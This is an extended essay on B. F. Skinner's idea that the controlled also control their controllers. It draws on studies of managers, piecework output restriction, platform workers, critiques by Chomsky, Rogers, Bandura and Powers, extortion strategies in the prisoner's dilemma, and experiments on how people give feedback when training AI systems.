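In *Cognition-behavior connections*, Gioia and Sims had 24 experienced managers each hold simulated appraisals with four subordinates whose work histories and performance differed. They videotaped all 96 meetings and sorted both people's remarks into categories. Such recordings could show whether a manager criticises more after criticism has produced an apology, which a questionnaire completed afterwards could not.

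*Effects of incentive, feedback, and manner of presenting the feedback* describes an experiment that did control the feedback leaders received. It involved 96 groups of four male undergraduates, each with a leader. Positive feedback made the leaders concentrate more on the task, and negative feedback made them more hostile or otherwise negative towards the group. So feedback can change what a leader says within one discussion. But this feedback came from the experimenter, who has a kind of authority over a student leader that the group lacks.

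*Reciprocal influence of subordinate reactions on the rating behavior, amount of supervision* (1989), a Virginia Tech thesis, is the most direct test of whether subordinates' reactions affect their supervisors. In it, 126 undergraduates each supervised a confederate for two twenty-minute sessions. The confederate reacted positively, negatively or not at all, and his work then improved, worsened or stayed the same. The hypothesis was that supervisors would rate him more leniently after either kind of reaction, and would supervise him more after a negative one and less after a positive one. Neither the ratings nor the amount of supervision changed significantly.

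This isn't strong evidence against reinforcement. If the conditions were equal in size, about 42 students saw each kind of reaction, and a comparison between groups that small will often fail to detect an effect of less than about 0.6 standard deviations. Two sessions also gave a supervisor only one chance to change his approach, whereas the mothers and sons Gerald Patterson studied had years of quarrels in which to learn what worked. A longer experiment could have the confederate speed up only after praise for some supervisors and only after criticism for others, and then swap the two arrangements, as Rosenfeld and Baer did with the interviewer's prompts. For now, the research on leadership supports Skinner's claim about influence much better than his claim about reinforcement.

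### Workers who decide what the employer finds out

Workers can also influence managers by controlling what managers learn. This matters most in piecework, where an employer pays for each unit a worker makes. To set the price, the employer needs to know how fast a person can do the job, which the workers know best.

In *Science and Human Behavior*, Skinner explained how an employer can use a worker's speed against him. Suppose a man makes 100 items a week for a wage of $50, and management offers him a dollar for every two items instead. He speeds up to 200 items and earns $100 a week. Because that seems high for his kind of work, management then requires three items per dollar. His 200 items now bring in only about $67, and to earn $100 he has to make 300, which is three times his original output for twice his original pay.

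Experimenters get very high rates of pecking from pigeons in the same way, by gradually requiring more pecks for food. Skinner thought piecework could be too effective, and he warned that a bricklayer paid by the brick may "burn himself out" in a few years. In his account, the employer does most of the shaping. But unlike pigeons, factory workers can foresee that working faster will lead their employer to require more work for the same pay, and previous workers can warn them about it.

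The sociologist Donald Roy worked as a drill operator in an American machine shop in 1944 and 1945. His 1952 paper about the job draws on records he kept of his own output and earnings. On jobs with a generous piece rate, he and the other operators stopped when they had earned enough to average about $1.25 an hour for the shift, and spent the remaining time talking or looking busy. They believed that if they turned in more, the company would time the job again and cut the rate. When the rate was too low for them to beat the guaranteed hourly wage, they worked slowly and took the guarantee.

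Their caution on the generous jobs looks reasonable when the pay is worked out. Suppose a worker makes 100 units a day at $1 each, earning $2,000 over 20 working days. If he makes 130 a day instead, he earns $650 in the first five days. The company then notices and cuts the rate so that 130 units pay $100. If he keeps up the pace for the other 15 days, he earns $1,500 more, for a total of $2,150. He has made 600 extra units for an extra $150, or 25 cents per extra unit.

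The bargain gets worse with time because all of the extra $150 came from the first week. After 40 days he'll have made 1,200 extra units for that $150, or 12.5 cents each. Slowing down won't undo the mistake either. If he goes back to 100 units a day after the cut, he earns about $77 a day and finishes the 20 days with roughly $1,804, almost $200 less than if he had never sped up.

If the new rate applies to everyone on the job, each colleague who still makes 100 units a day also loses about $23 a day. So they have good reason to tell a fast newcomer to slow down, even though he may not mind working hard for 25 cents a unit.

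Economists call this the ratchet effect, because a target raised after a good month seldom comes down. Holding back is difficult to observe in a factory because workers try to hide it. Eric Cardella and Briggs Depew (2018), in *Output Restriction and the Ratchet Effect*, avoided this problem by having people do a real task in a laboratory for piece rates. Participants held back when their own output determined their later pay rate. They largely stopped when the later rate depended on the output of a whole group.

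When an employer judges workers only as a group, a stranger in a laboratory may have no reason to hold back, because his output barely moves the group's average and slowing down reduces his pay. But group judgment also gives workers a reason to agree on a pace. Roy's operators could enforce one because they worked beside each other for months, so they could find out who was going too fast and make his life unpleasant.

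Workers who hold back output influence the rate-setter differently from the way a child screaming at the checkout influences a father. The father learns that giving in stops the noise. The rate-setter sees an ordinary day's output and leaves the rate alone because nothing seems wrong with it, so he learns nothing about how the workers would react if he changed it. Once he does cut the rate, they have trouble making him regret it. In the example, the company saves $23 a day on a worker who returns to his old pace. To make the cut unprofitable, the workers would have to slow down much further or leave, and either would cost them money too.

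### When software sets the work

An app that assigns jobs and records how long each one takes makes it harder for workers to hide how fast they work. A drill operator could finish early and look busy, but a courier's phone tracks his location. People managed by such apps have looked for other information they can still control.

In 2019, the Washington television station WJLA reported that ride-hailing drivers at Reagan National Airport were all switching off their apps for a minute or two shortly before several flights landed. The software registered a shortage of drivers and raised the fares, and the drivers then switched back on. Like Roy's operators, they had worked out how the price was set and supplied the figures that suited them. The method depended on everyone joining in, because a driver who stayed online would have got the next passenger while the others waited.

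This only works if workers understand the rule. In *The Invisible Cage* (2021), Hatim Rahman studied freelancers on a large online platform that scored them without explaining how. Some experimented with how they dealt with clients or what kind of contracts they took, hoping to raise their scores. Others tried to keep their scores from falling by doing less on the platform or avoiding unfamiliar clients. Like the flight instructor, a freelancer who changes something can't easily tell whether the change helped. Keeping the rule secret protects the platform's scores from tricks like the drivers', but it also leads freelancers to waste effort on changes that may do nothing.

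Workers can still affect the software despite the secrecy. If many freelancers avoid new clients, the platform will have trouble finding anyone to work for those clients, and its managers may change the rules. But they might change them without knowing why the freelancers stayed away, and the new rules could be worse for those freelancers.

### What the employer can still do

Workers can restrict their output or switch off an app only while they have the job. Skinner thought dismissal was the main threat behind an ordinary wage. The boss threatens to fire an employee who slows down and withdraws the threat when he speeds up, so the wage becomes something to lose. Skinner called wages an obvious advance over slavery, but he thought a standard wage used in this way was "not too great an advance". By his account of the slave driver, the employee's speeding up also reinforces the boss's threats.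 Regression to the mean will make those threats seem more effective than they are.

An employer can also redesign the job so that workers no longer choose their speed. On a production line, the belt sets the pace, and anyone who falls behind is noticed immediately. Skinner noted that pressure from the line is less personal than pressure from a boss, though whoever controls the line will be tempted to speed it up. The workers may hate the job just as much, but their dislike will show up in absences and resignations rather than in the rate of production, and only among those who can afford to stay home or quit.

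In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011), Gary Charness, Peter Kuhn and Marie Claire Villeval ran experiments in which participants played firms and workers. Workers held back a good deal when each was tied to one firm, but hardly at all when firms competed for workers or workers competed for firms. If firms compete, a productive worker whose pay is cut can go elsewhere, so he has less to fear from revealing how fast he is. If workers compete, someone who holds back may lose his place to someone who doesn't. Output is high in both cases, so a manager who looked only at output couldn't tell whether his workers felt secure or frightened.

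Laws can limit some of these powers. A European Union directive adopted in 2024 requires a human, rather than software alone, to decide whether to suspend or dismiss someone who works through a platform. That human may still approve the software's recommendation every time, but the worker can then dispute the decision with a person.

In his remark about the two pigeons, Skinner said that a leader is led by his followers only "to the extent that cooperation is necessary". The leading bird had one neighbour and couldn't eat without it. A delivery company with a hundred applicants for every vacancy doesn't need any particular driver's cooperation, although it does need somebody to drive. If one driver refuses a bad route, the company may have a replacement by the afternoon, but if all the drivers refuse it, the company probably has to change the route.

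## Whether mutual influence amounts to mutual control

Skinner's followers use "control" for something much weaker than command. Hunziker (2025), in *O controle do comportamento humano*, a commentary on one of Skinner's chapters, defines it as one event altering the probability of another. If a woman says "good morning" to a neighbour and he returns the greeting, her greeting has controlled his. Skinner's followers might therefore say that a courier controls a company when refusing a bad route changes what its dispatcher does that afternoon, though few other people would. Hunziker thinks readers might have resisted less if Skinner had chosen "influence".

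The definition works only if "altering" means causing. If it meant that two events occur together more often than chance predicts, all control would necessarily be mutual, because whenever B is more likely given A, A is also more likely given B. Open umbrellas are more likely when it rains, and rain is more likely when umbrellas are open, but opening an umbrella doesn't cause rain. Showing causation requires changing A and seeing whether B changes. Klein did this by having students smile or frown on cue, and their guest teachers responded.

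The weather also influences what people do. The linguist Noam Chomsky remarked that nobody doubts that his chance of going to the beach depends on the temperature, and that it doesn't take a science of behaviour to find this out.

### Chomsky on the vocabulary

Chomsky (1971), in *The Case Against B.F. Skinner*, argued that Skinner's statements about human affairs are false if taken literally and a poor substitute for ordinary words if taken loosely. For example, Skinner proposed that "You should read *David Copperfield*" can be translated as "You will be reinforced if you read *David Copperfield*." In the laboratory sense of "reinforced", this would mean that reading the book makes whatever led to reading it more frequent. Skinner presumably meant that the reader will enjoy the book, in which case "reinforced" adds nothing.

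Chomsky's best example is persuasion, which Skinner classed as a weak form of control. A doctor gives a smoker a convincing argument that he will die of lung cancer unless he quits, and he quits. The argument can't have reinforced his quitting, because it came first. It also didn't work just by mentioning pleasant and unpleasant things, because the same steps in a shuffled order would have mentioned them too and convinced nobody.

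Skinner could reply that the doctor's argument is a cue, and that the smoker heeds it because following doctors' advice has been reinforced before. That may explain why he listens to the doctor at all, but not why a sound argument persuades him when one with its steps shuffled doesn't.

Chomsky's criticism weakens Skinner's list of seven pairs more than it weakens the experiments. When Rosenfeld and Baer's double agent rewarded an interviewer's prompts, "reinforce" had its literal meaning, and the frequency of the prompts rose and fell with the reward. But the young offenders in Stockton mostly persuaded their counsellors, and calling that control adds nothing to saying that the counsellors were persuaded. Chomsky is right that the technical terms have to be justified separately in each case, and nobody has done this for most of Skinner's seven pairs.

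### Rogers on who chooses the ends

The psychotherapist Carl Rogers accepted that psychologists could control behaviour and were getting better at it, but he objected to the purpose. He debated Skinner at the American Psychological Association's annual meeting in Chicago in September 1956. Dooley recounts in *Kuhn and Psychology* that Rogers argued a science can find the best means to a goal but can't choose the goal. Engineers, for example, can work out how to build a bridge after somebody has decided to have one.

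In *Implications of Recent Advances in Prediction and Control of Behavior*, a paper from the same period, Rogers warned that psychologists were learning how to produce either "passive followers or independent citizens", and that educators and the wider community would have to choose between them. He had studied accounts of how interrogators prepared prisoners for confession in the Russian purge trials. The interrogators seemed to him to use many of the principles of psychotherapy in reverse, though he admitted that no objective research had verified this.

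The case of an interrogator shows why reciprocal control may not be reassuring. Suppose he tries threats, then kindness, then keeping the prisoner awake, and repeats whatever brings a confession closer. The prisoner's reactions shape his methods in detail, as Skinner said they would, but they don't change his aim, which his superiors gave him. Similarly, a teacher who wants silence above all can learn from her pupils' behaviour which threats produce it, without ever asking whether a silent class is learning anything.

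Skinner answered that "all men control and are controlled", including therapists. Rogers avoided directing his clients, and he reported that clients became more open and creative when their therapists refused to control them. According to a page of quotations from the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2021), Skinner thought that a therapist gives up control because he can help his client more that way. If so, the client's recovery reinforces the therapist's restraint, and Rogers himself is an example of reciprocal control. Skinner added that the control a therapist gives up passes to other forces in the client's world, such as family or an employer, and not to an inner self.

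This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a therapist can have no influence, but it leaves open who should choose the goals. Skinner again looked to the controller's circumstances, proposing in a passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record* that we ask under what contingencies people act like tyrants. That can be investigated, and the answer would be useful. But someone must then be both willing and able to change those contingencies, and a tyrant who has the power to do so has little reason to use it that way.

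### Bandura on what people expect

Albert Bandura, a Stanford psychologist, agreed that influence runs both ways but thought Skinner had described only part of it. In *The Self System in Reciprocal Determinism* (1978), he argued that a person's behaviour, surroundings and thoughts, including expectations and standards, all affect one another. For instance, viewers' preferences affect which programmes they watch, their viewing affects what television companies make, and what the companies make affects viewers' preferences.

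Expectations matter because people can respond to a consequence before it happens. The machine operators who held back their output expected a fast week to lead to a rate cut, and a newcomer could learn this from a colleague without losing any pay. People also reward and criticise themselves, so their standards matter too. A writer will replace a clumsy sentence even when nobody is there to praise the better one.

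Skinner would say that expectations and standards also come from consequences. On this view, the writer's standards were shaped by earlier teachers and editors, and the newcomer has learned that colleagues' warnings are usually worth heeding. That may well be right, but it weakens the claim that the two people in any particular pair control each other. If a teacher's standards come from her own schooling, her training and twenty earlier classes, her current pupils are one small influence among many.

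An experimenter could separate the two accounts by telling trainers that the rule has changed. Suppose a supervisor has learned that praise speeds up a worker, and the experimenter then tells her, truthfully, that from now on only criticism will. She should switch at once if expectations guide her, but if she needs fresh consequences, she should keep praising for a while and change as the praise fails. Both probably influence people. The foremen who read an invented production figure changed their manner before their teams had done anything, whereas Rosenfeld and Baer's interviewer changed his prompts without any such expectation.

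### Powers on what it takes to control something

William Powers, who founded perceptual control theory, defined "control" more strictly than Skinner did. In his sense, an agent controls something if it keeps that thing near a preferred level, called the reference value, when other forces push it away. A thermostat controls a room's temperature because it turns on the heating when an open window cools the room. The window also affects the temperature but doesn't control it, because it does nothing to restore any particular level.

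Powers (1990), in *Skinner's Mistake*, an essay he wrote after Skinner's death as a "salute from the opposition", applied this to the rat in the box. Skinner saw the apparatus and the food shaping the rat's behaviour. Powers saw an animal using the apparatus to get food. A simple model shows what he meant:

presses = G × (r − pellets eaten)

pellets eaten = presses/n + free pellets

Here r is the number of pellets the rat would like each day, n is the number of presses that earn one pellet, and G is how strongly the rat reacts to a shortage. If r is 100, n is 10 and G is 190, the rat presses 950 times a day and eats 95 pellets. If the experimenter then doubles n to 20, a rat that kept pressing at its old rate would get about 48 pellets, but this rat presses about 1,810 times and eats about 90. Nothing inside the rat has changed, and its pressing nearly doubles because it reacts to the shortage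 of pellets.

Powers thought Skinner had overlooked a conflict between his claim and his results. Skinner said that more reinforcement produces more behaviour, yet he got his highest rates of pecking by making food scarcer. According to Powers, later researchers who tried a wider range of work requirements found that very hungry animals worked harder when the same work earned more food, but once they had just about enough to survive on, they worked less as the amount earned increased.

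A defender of Skinner can answer that Skinner knew food reinforces a well-fed animal less. Powers's model also starts with a rat that already presses levers, and can't explain how it learned to. Powers recognised this and treated learning as a separate process, in which the animal reorganises itself when its old way of controlling fails. So his theory is a rival account of how much a trained rat presses, but it is compatible with something like Skinner's account of how the rat learned to press. The theory is useful here mainly because it comes with a test.

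The test for a controlled variable, which Powers had set out in earlier work, begins with a guess at what an animal or person is keeping steady. The investigator predicts how far a disturbance would move that variable if nothing opposed it, then applies the disturbance. If the variable moves as far as predicted, the guess was wrong. If it barely moves, the investigator looks for the action that cancelled the disturbance and checks that the subject can sense the variable. Preventing the subject from sensing it should allow the disturbance to move the variable.

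Suppose the guess is that the rat controls how much food it eats each day. To test this, the experimenter drops 20 free pellets into the dish. If the rat isn't controlling its intake, it should eat 20 more pellets than usual. In the model, it cuts its presses from 950 to 760 and eats only one more pellet, 96 instead of 95, so daily food passes the test.

The experimenter also passes the test, but the variable he controls is the rat's weight. Powers mentions the usual practice of keeping animals at 80 per cent of the weight they reach when they can eat freely. If an assistant feeds the rat at night, the experimenter will find it too heavy in the morning and give it less food until it is back at 80 per cent.

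It is much harder to find anything about the experimenter that the rat keeps steady. In another line that the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes, Skinner wrote that "Our apparatus was designed by the organism we study", because animals had led researchers to choose particular levers and rewards. But the rat influenced the design without controlling it. If a technician replaced the lever with a chain, the rat would learn to pull the chain and do nothing to get the lever back.

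Even the rat in the student cartoon, whose experimenter drops in food by hand at every press, probably controls its food supply rather than the experimenter. If he became forgetful, the rat would press more often, and the rate at which he fed it might recover. But if someone put a second dish of food in the cage, the rat would let that rate fall, because it would no longer need him to maintain its food supply.

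Some of the people in the earlier cases come closer to meeting this standard. The double agent picked a prompt and rewarded it until it became more frequent. Graubard's pupils wanted more praise and adjusted their smiles to get it. A baby that cries harder the longer its mother takes to respond may be controlling whether she holds it. The flight cadet doesn't meet the standard, because his landings didn't depend on his instructor. Mutual influence is common, but mutual control in this sense is much rarer.

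Two parties can also try to control the same thing. The rat presumably acts to raise its weight while the experimenter acts to keep it down, and the experimenter succeeds because he controls the food.

### Countercontrol

A rat in that position can do little except keep pressing, but people can use countercontrol, which Skinner divided into escape and attack in the chapter transcribed as *The Question of Control*. People escape by moving out of range, resigning, playing truant or leaving a church, and they attack through strikes, student protests and revolutions. Skinner's 1953 book also included a less overt form, which Spencer and colleagues describe as passive unresponsiveness, in which the person stays but doesn't do what he is told.

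Countercontrol differs from the kind of reciprocal control in which the weaker party rewards the stronger. Suppose a mother nags her son to wash up. If he does, the nagging stops and she gets clean plates, so she will nag again. If he goes out instead, he escapes the nagging but leaves the dishes dirty, and if this happens every evening, her nagging will start to extinguish. If he shouts at her, he may punish her nagging. All three responses give the boy relief, but only the first reinforces her nagging. In *Countercontrol in behavior analysis*, Delprato (2002) therefore limited the term to escape or avoidance that doesn't reinforce the controller and may even punish him.

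Not everyone keeps to Delprato's definition. Spencer and colleagues attribute to Skinner an example of countercontrol in which a caregiver responds to a child to stop the crying. On Delprato's definition, this isn't countercontrol by the caregiver, because picking the child up reinforces the crying. Hunziker complains that nobody has settled how unpleasant the control must be, or how long the change must last, for resistance to count as countercontrol. She would define countercontrol by the distribution of power. She argues that if two people have equal power over each other, it is impossible to say which is the controller and which is resisting.

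Skinner also noticed that people may not exert countercontrol when the control is pleasant. A government that raises money by taxation may lose the next election because voters resent paying. If it runs a lottery instead, people hand over their money willingly and feel free doing so. He thought exploitation could likewise go unopposed for a long time if the harm came late enough. The absence of protest is therefore poor evidence that people are being treated well, since the treatment may be pleasant now and harmful later.

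Even where people resist, Skinner expected little to come of it. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, he says that countercontrol leads "at best to a kind of uneasy equilibrium". Governments, churches and schools go about as far as they can without provoking revolt, apostasy or truancy. A school might keep adding homework until pupils began to stay away, and then stop, but that needn't be the right amount for learning algebra. Skinner wanted people to design a culture that looked beyond the immediate interests of both sides, which again raises Rogers's question of who the designers would be.

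Behaviour analysts have done surprisingly little research on countercontrol, a neglect Delprato called unfortunate. His references include two workplace studies from 1999 with countercontrol in their titles, one about pizza deliverers under a company driving policy and the other about telemarketers with quotas. Twenty years later, Spencer and colleagues knew of no other thorough case for reviving the concept, and their paper contains no new data.

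They connect countercontrol to a better-developed idea called counterpliance, which means doing the opposite of what a rule says because other people reward the defiance. Their example is a student who refuses to wear a mask in class during the pandemic and wins his friends' approval. Because the reward comes from his friends, his teacher may be wrong to assume that he will give up if she never gives in. Her firmness could even increase their approval. An observer using Skinner's two-person analysis would miss this unless they also watched the friends.

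### What makes the exchange unequal

Hunziker thinks the chapter she comments on lacks an account of power. Drawing on an earlier paper she wrote with Nicolodi, she treats power as the range of rewards and punishments a person can arrange for others, whether or not he uses it. When power is very unequal, each party still influences the other, but the weaker one can do so only in the ways the stronger one leaves open.

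Skinner's example of the slave and slave driver shows how small that share can be. The driver decides that slow work will lead to whipping. The slave can stop the whipping by working faster, but he can't decide what the driver will lose by using the whip. On many American plantations the driver was himself enslaved and answered to an owner or a white overseer, who might punish him if the gang fell behind. In that case the slave's faster work reinforced the driver's whipping, but the owner or overseer set the rule that made fast work valuable to the driver, and the slave could hardly influence them.

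The slave also could not leave. Patrols hunted people who ran away, and from 1850 a strengthened federal law helped owners recover them even from free states. A hired overseer could resign and look for another post. This difference matters because the threat of leaving makes a controller careful even before anyone leaves.

Being free to leave matters little to someone who has no alternative. Hunziker cites a proposal by Israel Goldiamond, a behaviour analyst, that people feel free to the extent that they have several real options, and coerced when they have only one. On this view, rewards can coerce people, as punishments can. Chomsky made a similar point using the example of universities that promote only people who say approved things. Nobody is punished, but a dissenter stays poor. If she can get a job at a university that accepts other views, the policy is an irritation. If every university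 follows it, she has to choose between her opinions and her career.

The last source of inequality is foresight. A person who can predict how the other will learn can choose consequences now to shape later behaviour. Solomon Northup, a free man whom kidnappers sold into slavery, described in *Twelve Years a Slave* (1853) how overseers did this on cotton plantations. On a newcomer's first day in the field, they whipped him to make him pick as fast as he could. They weighed his cotton that night, and he had to bring in the same weight every day afterwards. If he brought in much more, he could expect a heavier task the next day.

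The pickers understood this and had good reason to hold back. The overseers expected them to, so they measured newcomers' picking before they had a chance to learn. Foresight alone therefore didn't help the slaves much. A drill operator who saw a rate cut coming could work slowly and take the guaranteed wage, but a picker who picked less than his required weight was whipped.

"The slave controls the slave driver" is true in Hunziker's sense of control, in which one person's greeting controls the greeting given in return. By Powers's test, the slave might control how often he is hit, within limits, by working faster or slower, but he doesn't control whether the driver has a whip.

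### A rule that takes three times as much

The physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson found a way to measure this kind of inequality exactly. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (2012), they studied a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

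Suppose Ann plays Ben for a very long time. She chooses each move at random, with odds that depend only on what happened in the previous round. Ben may play however he likes. Each can guarantee an average payoff of at least 1 by always defecting, so anything above 1 counts as a surplus.

| Previous round | Ann's points | Ben's points | Chance that Ann now cooperates | Ann's surplus minus three times Ben's |
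|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only Ann cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only Ben cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 | 4 + 3 = +7 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

With these odds, Ann's average surplus will be three times Ben's whatever he does. The reason is that over a long game she must start cooperating about as often as she stops. She stops with a chance of 4/26 after both have cooperated and 13/26 after Ben has exploited her. She starts with a chance of 7/26 after she has exploited him, and never after both have defected. The starts and stops balance only if

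4 × (share of rounds in which both cooperate) + 13 × (share in which only Ann does) = 7 × (share in which only Ben does)

The numbers 4, 13 and 7 also appear in the table's last column, with minus signs on the first two. The balance therefore makes that column average zero over the game, so Ann's surplus is three times Ben's. Press and Dyson called such strategies extortionate.

Ben can still decide how large both surpluses are. If he always defects, Ann soon stops cooperating and they get 1 each. If he cooperates in half the rounds, chosen at random, he averages about 1.52 and Ann about 2.56. If he always cooperates, he gets about 1.91 and she gets about 3.73, whereas he would have got 3 with a partner who cooperated too. If Ben tries cooperating a little more and keeps doing whatever gets him more, he will end up cooperating every time.

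The players depend on each other. Ben's cooperation supplies Ann's surplus, and it would reinforce her rule if she were choosing between rules by their results. He can also resist by going back to constant defection, which would lower her score by about 2.73 points a round and his own by about 0.91. But that helps him only if Ann notices and changes her rule. If she doesn't, he loses nearly half his score for nothing. The game also doesn't let him leave to play with someone else. If he could, an offer of 3 points from another partner would end the extortion at once.

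People don't always give in as a purely adaptive player would. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion Subdues Human Players but Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, matched people with programs that played either extortionate or generous strategies. Each extortioner outscored its human opponent. But people refused to cooperate fully with the extortioners, which reduced their own earnings and reduced the extortioners' earnings more. The generous programs ended up earning more than the extortionate ones, so this countercontrol made extortion a bad policy.

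That result depends partly on the setting. In *Extortion Can Outperform Generosity in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2016), Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. A long game gives people time to learn that cooperating earns them more. They may also see no point in punishing a machine, since it can't feel ashamed and probably won't change its rule. People have better reason to resist extortion by another person.

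Ann's advantage in the model comes from having a fixed rule while Ben learns. A more capable player would also learn, and would consider how her moves change what the other player learns next. Foerster and colleagues built programs that do this in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018). In *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (2025), Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues reported that such programs learned to extort simpler ones, which adjust only to their opponent's current behaviour. When both programs could anticipate each other's learning, extortion was no longer advantageous and they could learn to cooperate.

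## People who train learning machines in experiments

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested whether people behave differently when they believe they are training an AI. If a program learns from people's responses, turning down a bad offer now may bring better offers later, whereas people have little to gain by punishing a program whose rule never changes.

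They used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30 per cent of the sum.

In the first experiment, 213 people played 24 rounds as responders. In each round, they received an offer of $1 to $6 out of a nominal $10. Half the offers supposedly came from other participants and half from an AI. The researchers told 110 of the responders that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a later session. A picture of a webcam reminded them of this in every round. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

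The responders who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the control group did, but accepted offers of $4 or more about as often. Whether an offer came from a person or from the AI made no significant difference.

Rejecting an offer cost players very little. The bonus was 5 per cent of what a player had earned in one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 could cost at most 15 cents. If each amount came up four times, a player who rejected every unfair offer lost 5 cents on average compared with one who accepted them all. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, so the effect might shrink if rejecting unfair offers cost a day's pay.

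The players might also have been trying to get better offers for themselves later, since the bonus in the later session was to be three times as large. A second experiment therefore added a group whose AI would face only other people. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the people who expected to meet the AI themselves, and both groups did so more often than the control group. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, reports similar results from a version in which nobody would ever meet the AI.

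That last result doesn't fit well with the idea that players were paying to make AI fair, because making an AI fair does no good if nobody will encounter it. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool suggests that the players "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". The webcam may also have affected their behavior, since people who feel watched may be more eager to stand up for themselves. Showing a control group the same webcam with a different caption would test this.

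### A habit without a reward

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) reported five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. They invited participants back for another session and told them that this time their choices would not train an AI. People who had trained one before kept rejecting more unfair offers, and the researchers concluded that the behaviour had become habitual. If the first session took only six minutes, as it did in 2023, participants had very little time to form a habit. They may instead have wanted to be consistent, or the first session may have convinced them that a $2 offer was an insult.

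In the 2023 experiments, at least, the AI's behavior didn't cause the change. The offers came in random order, so rejecting one didn't improve the next, and nobody saw the AI learn anything before the rejections increased. The players changed because of what the researchers had told them, like the foremen who read an invented production figure. This is an effect of knowing that one is a trainer, whereas Skinner's claim was about the effect of the trainee's responses.

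Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, had people train an AI to be the responder. Some of them would make offers to it in a later session. A selfish trainer who expected to do so should accept every low offer, which earns money immediately and teaches the AI to accept the trainer's own low offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers inferred that people rely more on intuition than on calculation when they train an AI. But someone who had thought carefully and wanted the AI to insist on fairness would also have rejected those offers.

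People may also need to keep in mind that they are training something. In Treiman, Ho and Kool's *Opting In?* (2026), some participants could choose whether to let their decisions train an AI and whether to read about how the training worked. Most agreed to the training, but most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. Because participants chose whether to read, those who did may already have cared more about fairness. In a second experiment, long and short explanations produced similar reading times and similar changes in behaviour.

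### Praise that depends on the learner's record

Trainers can respond to a learner's progress only if they can see it. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour round them, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them. After every step, the trainer used a slider to give feedback ranging from scolding and a mild electric shock to treats and praise, which the researchers scored from −50 to 50.

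The dogs weren't learning. Each behaved according to its label on the first two walks, and all of them took the detour on the third. The first step of that third walk received an average rating of +9.8 from trainers whose dogs had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dogs had been alright, and −10.8 from those whose dogs had been good. Trainers tended to reward the step when it was better than the dog's earlier behavior and to punish it otherwise.

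Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but those trainers might have been getting tired. Tiredness can't explain the differences in feedback between the dogs, because every trainer had watched two walks. The labels might explain some of the differences, since people may be more patient with a dog they have heard is bad.

Engineers call a learner's current rule for choosing actions its policy, so feedback of this kind is "policy-dependent". It resembles Skinner's shaping. MacGlashan and colleagues proposed modelling it with a quantity called the advantage function:

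A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here s is the learner's situation and a is an action. Q(s,a) is the total future reward expected if the learner takes that action now and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total expected if it chooses this action by its policy too. The advantage is how much better or worse the action is than what the learner usually does.

Suppose the route through the green squares is worth 2 points, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour has an advantage of 4 (6 − 2) for a dog that always walks through the green, and −4 (6 − 10) for a dog that always takes the best route. Under the same formula, praise fades as the dog improves. If a dog takes the best route with probability p and otherwise walks through the green, the advantage of the best route is 8 × (1 − p). That is 6 when the dog takes the best route a quarter of the time, 0.8 when it does so nine times in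 ten, and zero when it always does.

The formula fits the bad and good dogs but not the alright ones. A dog that always takes the detour gains and loses nothing by taking it again, so under the formula the trainer should leave the slider in the middle. Instead, these dogs got the harshest average rating, although the difference from the good dogs wasn't significant. Their trainers had given feedback on two walks and seen no improvement, and may have been punishing the lack of progress. If so, they were comparing the dog with what they expected it to have learned by then, not only with what it usually did.

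### A robot that forgot to stay

A program has to interpret fading praise correctly to learn from it. MacGlashan and colleagues designed one called COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, which adjusts itself after each piece of feedback:

change in θ = α × f × ∇ log π(a|s)

The policy π(a|s) is the probability that the program takes action a in situation s, and θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine it. The gradient, ∇ log π(a|s), is the direction in which to change those numbers to make the action more likely. The trainer's feedback is f, and α scales the adjustments. Even faint positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing.

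Suppose a robot has one adjustable number, θ, and its probability of staying still is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). θ starts at 0, so the robot stays still half the time. The gradient is 1 − p. If α is 0.5 and the trainer gives feedback of 4, θ rises to 1 and the probability of staying still rises from 50 to 73 per cent. If the trainer is less impressed the next time and gives only 2, the probability still rises, to about 78 per cent.

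An older program called TAMER treats feedback as a measurement of how good an action is and chooses the action with the highest estimate. Suppose a burst of praise has left the estimate at 5 for staying and 3.5 for moving forward. The robot stays, and its trainer, who now expects this, gives it a single reward of 1. If TAMER moves its estimate halfway towards each new measurement, the estimate for staying falls from 5 to 3. Moving forward now has the higher estimate, so the robot moves forward just after its trainer has praised it for staying.

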